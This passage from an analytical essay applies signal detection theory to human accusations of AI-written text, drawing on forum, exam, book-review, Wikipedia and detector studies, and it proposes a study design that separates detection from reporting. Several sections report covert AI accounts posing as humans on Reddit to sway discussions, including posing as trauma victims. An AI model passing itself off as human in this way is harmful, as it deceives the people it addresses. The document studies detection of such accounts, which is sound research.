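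If users instead accused 1% of human comments of being AI, and treated the AI accounts the same way, 478 AI comments would draw no accusations less than 1% of the time. The AI accounts would then have been accused *less* often than real people, perhaps because users found them more human, or because users liked their arguments and had less reason to challenge them. Knowing the human accusation rate would therefore help even if moderators had removed many accusations, provided they removed those against humans and AI equally.

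### Exam scripts at the University of Reading

Unlike forum users, exam markers have to read what is in front of them and have an official way to raise a concern. In a test at the University of Reading, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written exam answers under the names of invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, left 94% of the answers unflagged. The AI models of that time are now well out of date, but a new test could lead researchers and journalists to the same conclusion and would raise the same questions.

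The markers flagged 6% of the AI answers, so if they flagged only answers they suspected, they suspected at least that many. If they reported half of their suspicions, they suspected 12%, and if they reported a tenth, 60%.

The voicing rate depends on what a flag leads to. Markers have little reason to hold back if they can just tick a box labeled "possibly AI", but if a flag starts a misconduct case, they may have to defend it with stronger evidence than a feeling that the prose is too smooth. The rate also depends on the instructions, since markers who have just received guidance on AI are more likely to think of it than those looking for ordinary plagiarism.

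The 94% of AI scripts that got through is also compatible with different values of d′, depending on how often markers flagged scripts by real students. If they flagged 6% of those as well, the flags did not distinguish AI scripts from student ones, and d′ was 0. If they flagged 1%, d′ calculated from the flags would be 0.77, and if they flagged 0.1%, it would be 1.54. These values would be too low if markers randomly left some of their suspicions unreported.

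If students took the exam without supervision, some may have used AI too, which would inflate the false alarm rate. Scripts from before ChatGPT would avoid this, if the questions were suitable and the markers couldn't tell how old the answers were.

### Private reports and moderators' decisions

A forum user who doesn't want to accuse someone in public can report the comment to the moderators, and a researcher who reads the thread won't see the report. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues that "the first line of defense is the users themselves", and seven of the 15 moderators mentioned sharing enforcement with members.

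Most of what happens next is also out of sight. Moderators told Lloyd and colleagues that they look for telltale phrases, check the account's age and history, and compare the suspicious text with the user's other writing. Six of them pasted posts into detection software, although they knew it was unreliable. One r/ChangeMyView moderator said they didn't necessarily trust such tools and that "we always try to talk to the user". A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, a forum for simple explanations, said they might have to watch someone for a while before acting, to avoid banning a person who hadn't used AI.

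Moderators have identified covert AI accounts without any public accusation. When accounts using ChatGPT flooded r/AskHistorians, a forum where experts answer history questions, its moderators reported them to Reddit's staff, who dealt with the attack. A moderator of r/news described a more sophisticated operation, in which accounts built up a reputation through automated comments and then tried to sway a narrative. Both examples come from interviews in the summer of 2023, and it's unclear from the interviews whether members reported these accounts or moderators noticed them on their own.

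The forum where the Zurich accounts posted was less closely moderated. MacGregor recalls that r/ChangeMyView had recruited him as a moderator partly because it was getting so many reports. He isn't sure the team could have done anything about the accounts even if he had reported his suspicion. Members who know that moderators are overwhelmed have less reason to file a report, and if nobody acts on a report, it has no visible effect.

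The moderators expected members to be quite ready to report the comments once everyone knew the truth. Their announcement listed the 13 accounts and asked members *not* to report the comments, because the team already knew they all broke Rule 5. Reporting a comment takes little effort and doesn't publicly insult anyone, so uncertainty may have deterred people from reporting the accounts earlier. But they may equally have suspected nothing.

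The forum's records could help settle this by showing how many reports the 13 accounts received, for what reasons, and how this compares with other accounts that wrote similar numbers of comments. Neither the announcement nor the researchers' abstract gives these figures. The records would include people who obeyed Rule 3 and reported their suspicion privately, but would miss people like MacGregor, who saw through an account and told nobody.

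Results from one Reddit community may not apply to another, because Reddit lets each decide how to deal with AI content. For *AI Rules?* (2024), Lloyd and colleagues searched the written rules of about 88,000 English-language communities in 2023 and found that 4% had a rule about AI. Among the largest 1% of communities, 20% did. The search could miss rules that covered AI without mentioning it, such as a ban on plagiarism, and more communities may have adopted rules since. Where no rule prohibits AI, a user who recognizes an AI comment has no violation to report and may see no reason to mention it.

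Moderators can misread silence too. Seven of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed said that AI content had decreased after their community introduced a rule against it. They could be right, since a ban discourages people who want to follow the rules. But moderators count only what they or their members recognize, and users who continue after a ban have a reason to hide it better. The r/news moderator said they removed the obvious cases, "but there has to be a lot that we're missing".

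## Records of public AI accusations

Accusations of AI use may be rare on forums that prohibit them, as r/ChangeMyView apparently did, but on other sites people make them freely and may win approval for it. In the threshold formula, a reward for accusing has the opposite effect to a penalty. If the loss from a false accusation equals the gain from a correct one, a reward of r changes the second bracket to (1 − r)/(1 + r). The table shows the effect on a judge with a d′ of 1 who always uses the best threshold, at a base rate of 5%.

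| Reward for accusing | Best c | Comments accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.06% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.3% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 33% | 11% |

With a reward of 0.5, the judge makes about 20 times as many accusations, and most of them are wrong, although the judge's ability hasn't changed. With a reward of 1, the judge should accuse everyone.

### "AI slop" on Hacker News and Reddit

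*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) analyzed 25 million comments posted since 2023 on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum. An AI model judged a sample of 7,500 accusations of AI use, and the researchers classified 300 confirmed accusations by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking someone or policing the forum.

The share of accusations containing an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" now accounts for 94% of those labels. Older words for fakery, such as "shill" (a paid promoter) and "astroturf" (fake grassroots support), showed no such rise, so a general increase in hostility to inauthentic comments doesn't explain the change.

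The share of accusations that contain an insult can rise tenfold without people making more accusations. If 2 of every 100 accusations used to contain an insult and 20 do now, people may only have changed their wording from "ChatGPT wrote this" to "AI slop".

Calling something "slop" also doesn't always mean claiming that AI made it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) notes that users of anonymous forums such as 4chan already used the word for lazily made movies in the 2010s. Cambridge Dictionary's 2025 definition covers very low-quality online content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", so human writing can qualify too.

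The accusers may also be different people. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), anti-AI communities on Reddit have grown quickly, and their members could add many insults even if no one else became more willing to accuse. That wouldn't explain the rise on Hacker News, though.

Miklian and Katsos compared accused comments with similar comments that drew no accusation. Their most important result for detection is that prose features which statistically separate AI from human text didn't predict which human comments people accused. They conclude that the accusations serve to police who seems authentic, but don't screen for AI.

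The strength of this evidence depends on how the comments were identified as human, which the abstract doesn't explain. All the comments were posted after ChatGPT's release, so their dates don't show that people wrote them. If software selected the human comments by their prose, it would have removed those with the most AI-like features, leaving less variation that could predict an accusation. If nobody removed AI comments, some of the accusations counted as false were correct.

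Even if humans wrote every comment, the comparison covers only false accusations. It counts against the idea that accusers rely on the measured features, because accusers who did would sometimes accuse humans who write that way. But accusers who look for leftover chatbot boilerplate or check an account's history could catch many AI comments without making those false accusations.

A matched comparison could provide evidence about hits if researchers knew whether a person or AI wrote each comment in both groups. If AI wrote 20% of the accused comments and 10% of the others, and the others were typical of the forum, people would be accusing AI comments a little over twice as often as human ones. Calculating d′ would also require the overall accusation rate, which the comparison can't provide because researchers choose how many accused and unaccused comments to include. If people accused one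 comment in 1,000, the hit rate would be 0.2% and the false alarm rate 0.09%, which gives a d′ of about 0.25 without accounting for suspicions that people didn't voice.

### Accusations against books

Some accusations in book reviews are certainly false. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, and an AI model flagged 38 as suspecting AI authorship. One 2024 review said a 2018 book was mostly "AI generated", and another review made a similar charge against a 2019 book. Both books came out before ChatGPT existed. Dibia suggests that "AI-generated" is becoming a general complaint about formulaic writing.

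The published counts also allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Dibia gives results for all the books and for those published in 2023 or later, which leaves 223 critical reviews of older books. Two of these (0.9%) accused the book of being AI-written. A third flagged review was from 2018 and speculated about a ghostwriter. The rate would be higher without the reviews written before ChatGPT, when people had no reason to suspect AI.

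Reviewers of newer books accused them of being AI-written in 34 of 640 reviews (5.3%). The hit rate depends on how many of the books were AI-written, which nobody knows. If a fifth of the reviews concerned AI-written books, and reviewers falsely accused new human-written books as rarely as old ones, the hit rate would be 23% and d′ would be 1.6. If half did, the hit rate would be 10% and d′ would be 1.1. These estimates may be too high, because a recent publication date may make readers more likely to suspect that a human-written book is AI-written.

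A book's subject also seems to affect how readily people suspect AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% blamed AI when the book was in a category about AI, compared with 4.4% in nontechnical categories such as gardening and history. Readers may think of AI more easily when a book is about it, or AI may write more of those books.

Amazon reviewers have little reason to hold back. The site first shows the reviews that other shoppers found most helpful. Of the 18 critical reviews collected in this order for the book accused most often, 9 alleged AI authorship.

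Dibia argues that accusations from several independent reviewers who cite concrete evidence are stronger evidence than a single accusation, and Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose 5% of books are AI-written, and 10% of critical reviews of AI-written books make the accusation, compared with 1% for human-written books. If a book has ten critical reviews, the probability that it is AI-written is 18% with one accusation, 71% with two, and 96% with three. The number of reviewers who don't make the accusation also matters, because a human-written book with 300 critical reviews would get about three accusations by chance.

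The reviewers also have to be independent. They can read each other's reviews, and the same quality in a book can mislead several of them. Four of the six accusations against computer security books concerned one exam guide, and such guides are formulaic because they follow the exam's published objectives. Evidence such as AI-made pictures or an author who doesn't seem to exist is harder to explain away. Eight books had at least two flagged reviews, and reviewers of four of those books cited this kind of evidence.

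### Conflicting signs of AI writing

People do not agree on what AI writing looks like, so there is no single description to test for accuracy. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 high school and college students in Vermont and analyzed 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed to contain AI text. The students thought AI writing was neutral and unemotional, whereas the editors complained of enthusiasm and a promotional tone.

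Both groups could be right. People expect feeling in messages from friends and neutrality in encyclopedias, so AI text could stand out in opposite ways in the two settings. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often suspect AI when writing doesn't suit its context. The researchers didn't check who wrote the texts, so the conflict between the groups isn't evidence that d′ is zero in either.

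The students' disagreements with each other are harder to reconcile. Some associated AI writing with errors, others with flawless grammar. Some thought it was flowery, while others thought it was plain. Yet over 90% felt they could recognize it at least sometimes. Like some of the students, Amazon reviewers cited bad grammar as a sign of AI, while the expert readers Russell and colleagues tested looked for perfect grammar.

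The Wikipedia tags also show why a count of accusations can overstate how many people suspected AI text. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags. In early 2026, 63 to 78% of tags came with a reason of at least four words, but by August and September only 20 to 26% did. Many editors now give just a link, often to a noticeboard where others have discussed AI text. An editor who tags a page because of the noticeboard isn't making an independent judgment.

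People may accuse someone of using AI without suspecting it. Students read an exchange in which one person called ghosting (cutting off contact without explanation) "never ok", another said it could be more complicated, and the first replied "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought the accusation was meant to shut the other person down.

The two-stage model assumes that every accusation starts with a suspicion, so accusations meant only as insults distort the calculation. In the earlier example, readers accused 4% of AI comments and 1% of human ones, which gives a d′ of 0.58. If they also used "AI" as an insult against another 2% of each, the rates would be 6% and 3%, and d′ would fall to 0.33.

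### Who is wrongly accused

In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) studied whom people wrongly suspect of using AI. They asked participants to judge press releases attributed to fictional freelancers. Humans had written all the texts, so every suspicion was wrong, although the researchers had reworded parts of half the texts to sound like AI.

People suspected AI in 42% of cases when the freelancer appeared to be a man and 35% when the freelancer appeared to be a woman. The gap appeared only for the reworded texts, so a general readiness to suspect men doesn't explain it well. In a separate experiment, people suspected East Asian freelancers more often than White Americans (also 42% versus 35%), but this difference was no longer significant in an analysis that included writing style. Suspicion rates for Black and White freelancers didn't differ reliably.

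Participants knew that the freelancers might have used AI, and they gave their ratings privately. The experiments therefore don't show whom people would accuse in public without being asked.

Most records of public accusations are individual cases. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Jenny Campbell, a deaf Reddit user who had to defend herself against accusations of using AI about a dozen times in five months. She stopped using em dashes and began adding mistakes to her comments. Karnaukh studied similar accounts by academic authors in *Your Text Looks Like from GPT*. Such cases show that false accusations can change how people write, but they don't show which groups are accused most often.

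The main evidence on autistic writers concerns detection software. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After adjustment for length and other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. They were 50% higher in a second analysis, which used only the first 300 words of longer posts.

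Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from where people posted, and some of the newer posts may have been AI-written. No human judges took part, so the study can't show whether people make the same mistake. Autistic people have described being falsely accused by readers and teachers, but nobody has measured how often this happens to them compared with other writers.

The kind of text a detector checks can matter far more than the difference between those forums. In *Style as a Confound*, apparently the same OpenAI detector flagged 93% of academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. The study's 13 detectors had false alarm rates ranging from 0 to 100%.

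Agreement between detectors isn't necessarily independent confirmation either. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives more detail on the 91 essays by non-native speakers that seven detectors flagged 61% of the time on average. If the detectors had erred independently, about 3% of the essays would have been flagged by all seven. The actual share was 20%, which suggests that the same features caused many of the errors.

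Software errors can lead people to make false accusations. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that editors use imperfect detectors to screen submissions and that some writers say they were falsely accused. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said they had been falsely accused over schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as White and Latino teenagers. The teachers may have relied on their own judgment, software or both.

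People can also disagree about what makes an accusation false. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that academics have no consensus on where acceptable AI assistance ends and dishonesty begins. Before classifying an accusation as a hit or a false alarm, a researcher has to decide whether a human draft polished by a chatbot counts as AI.

### Four ways to double the number of accusations

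Suppose AI writes 5% of the comments on a forum. Its readers have a d′ of 1, a criterion of 1.5 for suspecting AI and a voicing rate of 10%. If one reader judges each of 10,000 comments, they will make about 30 accusations in total. Each change in the table raises the total to about 60.

| | AI comments accused | Human comments accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 22 | 27% |
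| Voicing rate rises to 20% | 16 | 43 | 27% |
| Criterion falls to 1.15 | 13 | 47 | 22% |
| AI share of comments rises to 27% | 43 | 17 | 72% |
| d′ rises to 2.7, with the same false alarm rate | 38 | 22 | 64% |

The total alone isn't enough to tell which of these changes happened. If the comments, the readers and their ability stay the same, a rise in accusations means that readers need less evidence to suspect AI, voice a larger share of their suspicions, or both. Accusations against comments written before ChatGPT but shown without dates could reveal such a shift even as AI text becomes more common.

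To measure sensitivity, researchers need to know who wrote the comments that nobody accused, as well as who wrote the accused ones. Most accusations are correct in both of the last two rows, in one because there is more AI text to find and in the other because readers are better at finding it. Knowing who wrote all the comments would distinguish the two cases, because readers accuse 1.6% of AI comments, the same as before, when only the AI share has risen, but 7.6% when their ability has improved.

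## How to design and analyse a study that separates detection from reporting

Researchers who study public accusations rarely know whether a person or an AI wrote the comments that drew no accusation. They can avoid this problem by running some of the accounts themselves, in a discussion whose members have agreed to be studied. If they also ask those members which comments they privately think are AI-written, they can measure sensitivity, the criterion and the voicing rate in the same people.

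Suppose researchers run a two-week online discussion. They randomly assign 400 participants to 40 rooms of ten, then add one AI account and one human control account to each room. All results in this example are invented.

### Setting up the rooms

The study measures the false alarm rate with control accounts written by people. Ordinary participants can't serve as controls because some may paste in text from a chatbot, so a hired writer runs each control account from a computer without chatbot access. The writer and the AI get the same instructions about which opinions to defend, how often to post and how long to wait before replying. Otherwise, participants could tell the accounts apart by their topics or schedules.

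Each room needs its own pair of accounts, with different personas and writers. If all 40 AI accounts used the same persona, the results would apply only to that persona.

During the two weeks, the software logs which posts each participant has had on screen, since nobody can suspect an account they haven't seen. Coders who don't know which accounts are AI search the threads for public accusations. Participants can also report a post privately to the moderators. They explain why in a text box, because a ready-made "suspected AI" button would suggest the idea to them.

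When the discussion ends, but before the researchers reveal anything, every participant privately answers three kinds of question:

1. What was your impression of this member? (The list includes both accounts and a few other members.)
2. How likely is it that this member was an AI, from 1 ("sure it was human") to 6 ("sure it was AI")?
3. One of these two members was an AI. Which one?

The order matters because each question reveals more of the study's purpose than the one before. Yan and colleagues also collected short impressions, averaging 12 words, but they did so alongside the question of whether each teammate was an AI, so the impressions can't show what people had thought of on their own.

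In the third question, half of the participants should be asked to pick the AI and half to pick the human, because Zhao and colleagues found that this wording affects how well people do. The software should also randomize which account appears on the left.

### From counts to d′, c and the voicing rate

Suppose all 400 participants saw both accounts, and a rating of 4 or more counts as suspicion. Everyone who accused or reported an account also rated it 4 or more.

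| | AI account | Control account |
|---|---|---|
| Accused it publicly | 12 (3%) | 3 (0.75%) |
| Only reported it privately | 20 (5%) | 9 (2.25%) |
| Suspected it in the private rating | 160 (40%) | 60 (15%) |

In the forced choice, 284 participants (71%) identified the AI account.

The private ratings give a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 15%, so d′ is 0.78 and c is 0.64. The forced choice also gives a d′ of 0.78. The two values won't match this closely in real data, but a large gap between them would be a reason to doubt the model's assumptions or to ask whether seeing the accounts side by side helped.

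Participants held 220 suspicions and voiced 44 of them publicly or in a report, so the voicing rate is 20%. Fifteen of the 220 (7%) became public accusations.

Participants could pick the AI account out of a pair 71% of the time, but 97% of them never accused it in the threads. A researcher who read only the threads might conclude that the account had passed as human. Comparing public accusations against the two accounts would give a d′ of 0.55, which is too low because participants never posted most of their suspicions.

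### Whether asking creates suspicion

Some of the 160 participants who rated the AI account as probably AI may not have suspected it until they saw the question. In Zhu and Molnar's experiments, a short reminder about chatbots changed how people viewed the sender of an email. If the question creates suspicion, the count of 220 is too high, and the true voicing rate is above 20%.

The first question provides an upper limit. Suppose 72 participants mention AI when describing the AI account, and 24 when describing the control account, for a total of 96 suspicions. The true total is probably higher, because some people who suspected AI won't have mentioned it. If all 44 voiced suspicions are among the 96, the voicing rate is 46%. The researchers can report that participants voiced between 20% and 46% of the suspicions they held during the discussion.

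To measure the effect of asking directly, the researchers can run another 40 rooms in which participants also answer the first two questions after one week. In the original rooms, nobody has asked about AI by then, so the second week there shows what people do unprompted. Suppose these are the shares of participants who accuse or report each account in the second week:

| | AI account | Control account |
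|---|---|---|
| Not yet asked | 4% | 1.5% |
| Asked after one week | 8% | 3% |

The early questionnaire doubled accusations and reports against both accounts, leaving the ratio between the two accounts unchanged. If final ratings are also higher in the rooms that received the questionnaire, it made people more suspicious, but if the ratings are the same, it only made people more willing to speak up.

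If asking about AI only makes people more suspicious in general, it lowers c but needn't change d′. Asking is therefore a bigger problem for measuring c and the voicing rate than for measuring d′. But the question may also lead people to think back over the posts and notice clues they had missed. The d′ from the questionnaire then measures how well they can detect AI when asked, which may be better than they do while chatting.

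### Changing one thing at a time

The three measures are useful only if each responds to the influence it is meant to capture. Researchers can test this by randomly varying the base rate, the payoffs and the norm against accusing.

Researchers can vary the base rate after participants have answered the questions about their own room. They truthfully tell each participant that two, five or eight of ten accounts from other rooms are AI, and the participant then rates all ten. For a d′ of 0.78, the best criterion under the threshold formula is 1.77 when two are AI and −1.77 when eight are. People will probably shift their criterion less than that, as they do in most experiments, but c should fall as the share of AI accounts rises, and d′ should stay about the same.

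A study can vary the payoffs for the same task. Some participants earn 10 cents for each correct answer. Others also lose 20 cents each time they label a human account as AI, which raises the best criterion from 0 to 1.4 if half of the accounts are AI.

The rule about calling other members bots has to vary by room, because everyone in a room sees the same rules. Some rooms have a rule against it, others have a rule inviting it, and the rest have no rule about it.

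| Change | d′ | c in private ratings | Voicing rate in the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stated share of AI | same | falls | not affected |
| Penalty for calling a human AI | same | rises | not affected |
| Rule against public accusations | same | same | falls |
| More convincing AI persona | falls | may change | may change |

The last row checks that the measure of d′ is sensitive enough to register a change, since a measure that is too crude would also stay the same in the first three rows. Researchers should also analyse public accusations and private reports separately. A rule against accusing may lead people to report privately what they would otherwise have posted. If so, the voicing rate will fall less than it appears to from the threads. If private suspicion falls as well, the rule has also made people think less about AI.

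### The same check on language models

*Represented but misread*, the November 2026 study of language models as judges, ran the base-rate check. It told the models that about 20, 50 or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-written, and compared their answers at 20% with those at 80% across 72 combinations of model, training stage, text type and order of the answer options.

The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of the 72 comparisons and never the other way. In the remaining 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion couldn't move. Across all 72 comparisons, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.19, while sensitivity changed by an average of only 0.14, with no consistent direction.

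So the model of two curves and a threshold held approximately. The interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 comparisons, compared with about four expected by chance alone. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough at both shares, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in three. Researchers who run this check on people should decide beforehand how large a change in d′ they will tolerate, because a big enough sample will reveal some change.

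The 24 stuck comparisons resemble a forum where nobody accuses anyone. The study could still calculate d′ for them because it used the probabilities the models assigned to each answer, which work like confidence ratings. This is a good reason to collect confidence ratings from people too.

Just adding a sentence about the share of AI texts moved the criterion by 0.42 on average, so a study with people should include a group that hears no figure. In one model, Gemma 3 4B, the effect of the stated share fell by about half when the sentence gave the human share first. To balance this, researchers can give each order to half of the participants.

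Before post-training, the process that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the six models shifted their answers in response to the stated share only 6 to 51% as much as an ideal judge would. After post-training, five of the six shifted more than the ideal judge would. So for the validity check, the direction of the shift matters more than its size.

### Getting honest private answers

Participants may hide a suspicion even in a private questionnaire, out of politeness or because they fear losing their payment. A bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to answer truthfully, provided their answers have no consequences for the people they judge. Answers did have such consequences in the lie-detection experiment by von Schenk and colleagues.

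For probability ratings, the bonus should reward people for stating exactly what they believe. One such scheme pays

$1 × [1 − (stated probability − outcome)²]

where the outcome is 1 if the account was AI and 0 if it was human. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of AI can expect 79 cents for saying 70%, but only 75 cents for saying 50% and 70 cents for saying 100%. The researchers should announce the bonus after the discussion. If participants know about it earlier, they may hunt for AI accounts, and the study no longer shows what they do unprompted.

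When people have a stronger reason to hide a suspicion, such as a rule they broke or a tip they received, researchers can use randomized response, a survey technique used for sensitive subjects since the 1960s. The question might be "Did you suspect during the discussion that this member was an AI?" Each participant secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a 1 answer "yes" whatever the truth, those who roll a 6 answer "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. Since a "yes" may come from the die, it doesn't prove that the participant suspected anything.

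The researchers don't know who rolled what, but they know the odds:

observed "yes" share = 1/6 + (4/6) × true "yes" share

If 30% answer "yes", the die accounts for 16.7 points. The remaining 13.3 points come from the two thirds who answered truthfully, so the true share is 13.3/66.7, or 20%.

Researchers have to correct the rates before they calculate d′. If 38% answer "yes" about the AI account and 26% about the control account, the uncorrected rates give a d′ of 0.34. The corrected rates, 32% and 14%, give a d′ of 0.61.

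Randomized response protects privacy but makes estimates less precise. At a true share of 20%, it needs about three times as many people as a direct question for an equally narrow interval. Researchers also can't tell which individuals were suspicious, so they can estimate the voicing rate only for a whole group. And some people refuse to say "yes" when the die requires it. If a quarter of the people required to say "yes" refuse in the example with 30%, the estimate falls from 20% to 14%. It therefore makes sense to ask most participants directly and use randomized response for a random subset. If the subset reports clearly more suspicion, people are holding back when asked directly.

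### Differences between judges and between accounts

The simple formulas treat all 400 participants as one judge and all 40 AI accounts as interchangeable. A regression can estimate the same quantities without this assumption. In its basic form,

probability of answering "AI" = Φ(d′ × x − c)

where x is ½ for an AI account and −½ for a human one. Putting in ½ gives the hit rate, and putting in −½ gives the false alarm rate. The researcher then lets c and d′ vary from judge to judge, and adds a term for each account, since some accounts seem more like AI than others whoever runs them. Statisticians call this a mixed or multilevel model.

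This can make a large difference. In *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) fitted such a model to simulated data based on a real lie-detection experiment, with 106 judges making 40 judgments each. They estimated d′ at 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If they had treated the 4,240 judgments as independent, the interval would have extended only about 0.08 on either side of the estimate, which would have looked like proof that people can't detect lies. Zloteanu and Vuorre concluded instead that they needed more data.

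Adding judges without adding accounts won't always help. If how AI-like accounts seem varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, a study with five AI accounts and five controls has a margin of error of at least 0.62 for d′, no matter how many judges take part. With 40 of each, the minimum falls to 0.22. This is the main reason for using 40 small rooms instead of one large one.

Mixed models also help with rates of 0 or 1. Landy notes that adding half a trial to all four cells is a less biased correction than changing only the row with the extreme rate. But when rates are very low, the correction largely determines the estimate of d′. Suppose 4 of 400 participants accuse the AI account and none accuse a human. With half a trial added to every cell, d′ is 0.74 if 400 people saw a human account, and 1.38 if 4,000 did.

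A mixed model needs no such repair, because it estimates each person's values partly from everyone else's. But it can't supply information that the data lack. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) fits several models to memory ratings from 48 people, one of whom never used the lowest rating. When the model estimated each person's thresholds separately, its estimate of the lowest threshold for the person who never used that rating depended only on the starting assumptions.

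With separate thresholds or shared ones, though, the average d′ was nearly identical.

The researcher can also use the six-point ratings to test for unequal spread, by estimating five thresholds instead of one and letting the curve for the AI accounts have a different spread from the curve for the human ones. If the spreads clearly differ, d<sub>a</sub> should replace d′. According to *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, experiments in many fields have found a wider signal curve, so equal spread is a poor assumption to make without checking.

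The same kind of model can treat "not sure" as a middle category between "human" and "AI". This is better than dropping those answers or counting them as "human", which changed the apparent criterion a lot in the data from Yan and colleagues. A six-point scale avoids the problem because it has no midpoint, so even a doubtful participant has to lean one way.

### Showing that people can't tell

A study that fails to find an ability hasn't shown that the ability is absent. In the simulated lie-detection data, the best estimate of d′ was very close to zero, but the interval included 0.38. Someone with that d′ would pick the liar from a pair about 61% of the time.

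The opposite mistake is to treat a small ability as no ability. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyzed 14 lie-detection experiments with 2,349 people and found that performance can be poor in absolute terms and still substantially better than chance. Reporting only that performance was poor, or only that it was above chance, gives an incomplete result.

To support an undetectability claim, researchers have to name the smallest d′ that would matter before they collect data. They then run an equivalence test to check whether the true d′ is closer to zero than that limit. If the limit is 0.3, the test succeeds at the usual 5% level when the whole 90% interval for d′ lies between −0.3 and 0.3. A d′ below −0.3 also counts against the claim.

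How small a d′ can be treated as negligible depends on how the judgements will be used. A single reader with a d′ of 0.3 picks the AI from a pair only 58% of the time, which is little practical help. But if 25 such readers judged the same account and their errors were independent, their average impression would have a d′ of 1.5. A platform that pools reports might therefore care about an ability too small for any one reader to notice.

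Yan and colleagues' interval for d′ runs from −0.007 to 0.257. If they had chosen a limit of 0.3 in advance, their data could have supported the claim that any ability to detect AI was smaller than that, but the data could not have supported the same claim for a limit of 0.2. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because its width matches what one gets by treating all 1,572 judgments as independent, even though each participant made two and teammates shared a conversation.

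The table shows how many independent forced choices a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an ability of a given size when it exists (third column), or of ruling out an ability that large when the true d′ is zero (last column).

| Smallest d′ that matters | Accuracy | Choices to detect it | Choices to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 100 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 275 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 620 | 680 |
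| 0.1 | 53% | 2,470 | 2,700 |

When judges have a neutral threshold, a yes-or-no task needs about as many items of each kind, AI and human, as a forced-choice task needs pairs. It needs more when judges are reluctant to answer "AI". With a criterion of 1.5, detecting a d′ of 0.3 takes about 665 items of each kind, compared with 275 at a neutral threshold.

The 400 choices in the example aren't independent, because ten people in each room judge the same pair of accounts. If answers within a room have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 choices contain as much information as about 210 independent ones. The interval for d′ then runs from about 0.54 to 1.05, which still excludes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.3, the researchers would need about 53 rooms.

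### Estimating how much AI a real forum contains

The researchers know the base rate in their own rooms. To apply the results to a real forum, they also need its base rate, which determines how many accusations are correct and whether readers' caution makes sense there. Detection software can help, but its raw counts are misleading. If a detector's errors are known, the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

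*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a more elaborate version of this correction for 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. It takes the detectors' false alarm rates from pages collected before 2022 and their hit rates from texts whose source is known. A statistical model estimates these error rates together with the share of pages containing AI text, so uncertainty about the detectors widens the interval for the final figure.

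That study shows why error rates should be measured on the same kind of text the detector will be used on. The researchers had set their main detector to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection. It flagged 4.5% of old English-only web pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It caught about 73% of English AI text. If it flagged 20% of the comments on an English forum and had the same error rates there as on the English-only text, the true share of AI comments would be about 23%. Using the 1% false alarm rate from the test collection would give 26 or 27% instead, and using the 28.5% rate would give a negative share, which is impossible.

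Hit rates can also be wrong, for example when a detector is tested on texts it was trained on. The study left out one test collection because the detector's developers had used texts from it in training. Including that collection would have raised the apparent hit rate from 73% to 90% and made the estimated share of AI text about a fifth too low.

A second detector adds information only if it makes different mistakes from the first. On old English-language pages, the study's two detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. The researchers excluded a third, commercial detector from the estimate because it tended to miss the same AI texts as the main detector, which came from the same company.

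Forum comments are harder to test because many are shorter than the 500 characters the web study required. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on human texts from before 2020 and AI versions of them. Three commercial detectors wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of long excerpts from novels, but 0.5 to 2.4% of short product and restaurant reviews. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31 to 78% of human texts, depending on the genre. A researcher should therefore run the detector on pre-ChatGPT comments from the same forum, split by length.

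Jabarian and Imas also recommend choosing the highest acceptable false alarm rate first, then setting the detector's threshold to meet it. This is especially useful when AI is rare, because a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can then make the estimate badly wrong.

### Objections

Participants can't consent to AI accounts they don't know about, but they can agree to a study that withholds some details until the end, then learn everything and decide whether the researchers may keep their data. Yan and colleagues obtained consent and ethical approval for a study with hidden AI teammates and fully debriefed the participants, so the deception in the Zurich experiment on Reddit wasn't the only way to study the question. Even if participants consent, the AI accounts shouldn't pose as trauma victims or give advice that could hurt someone.

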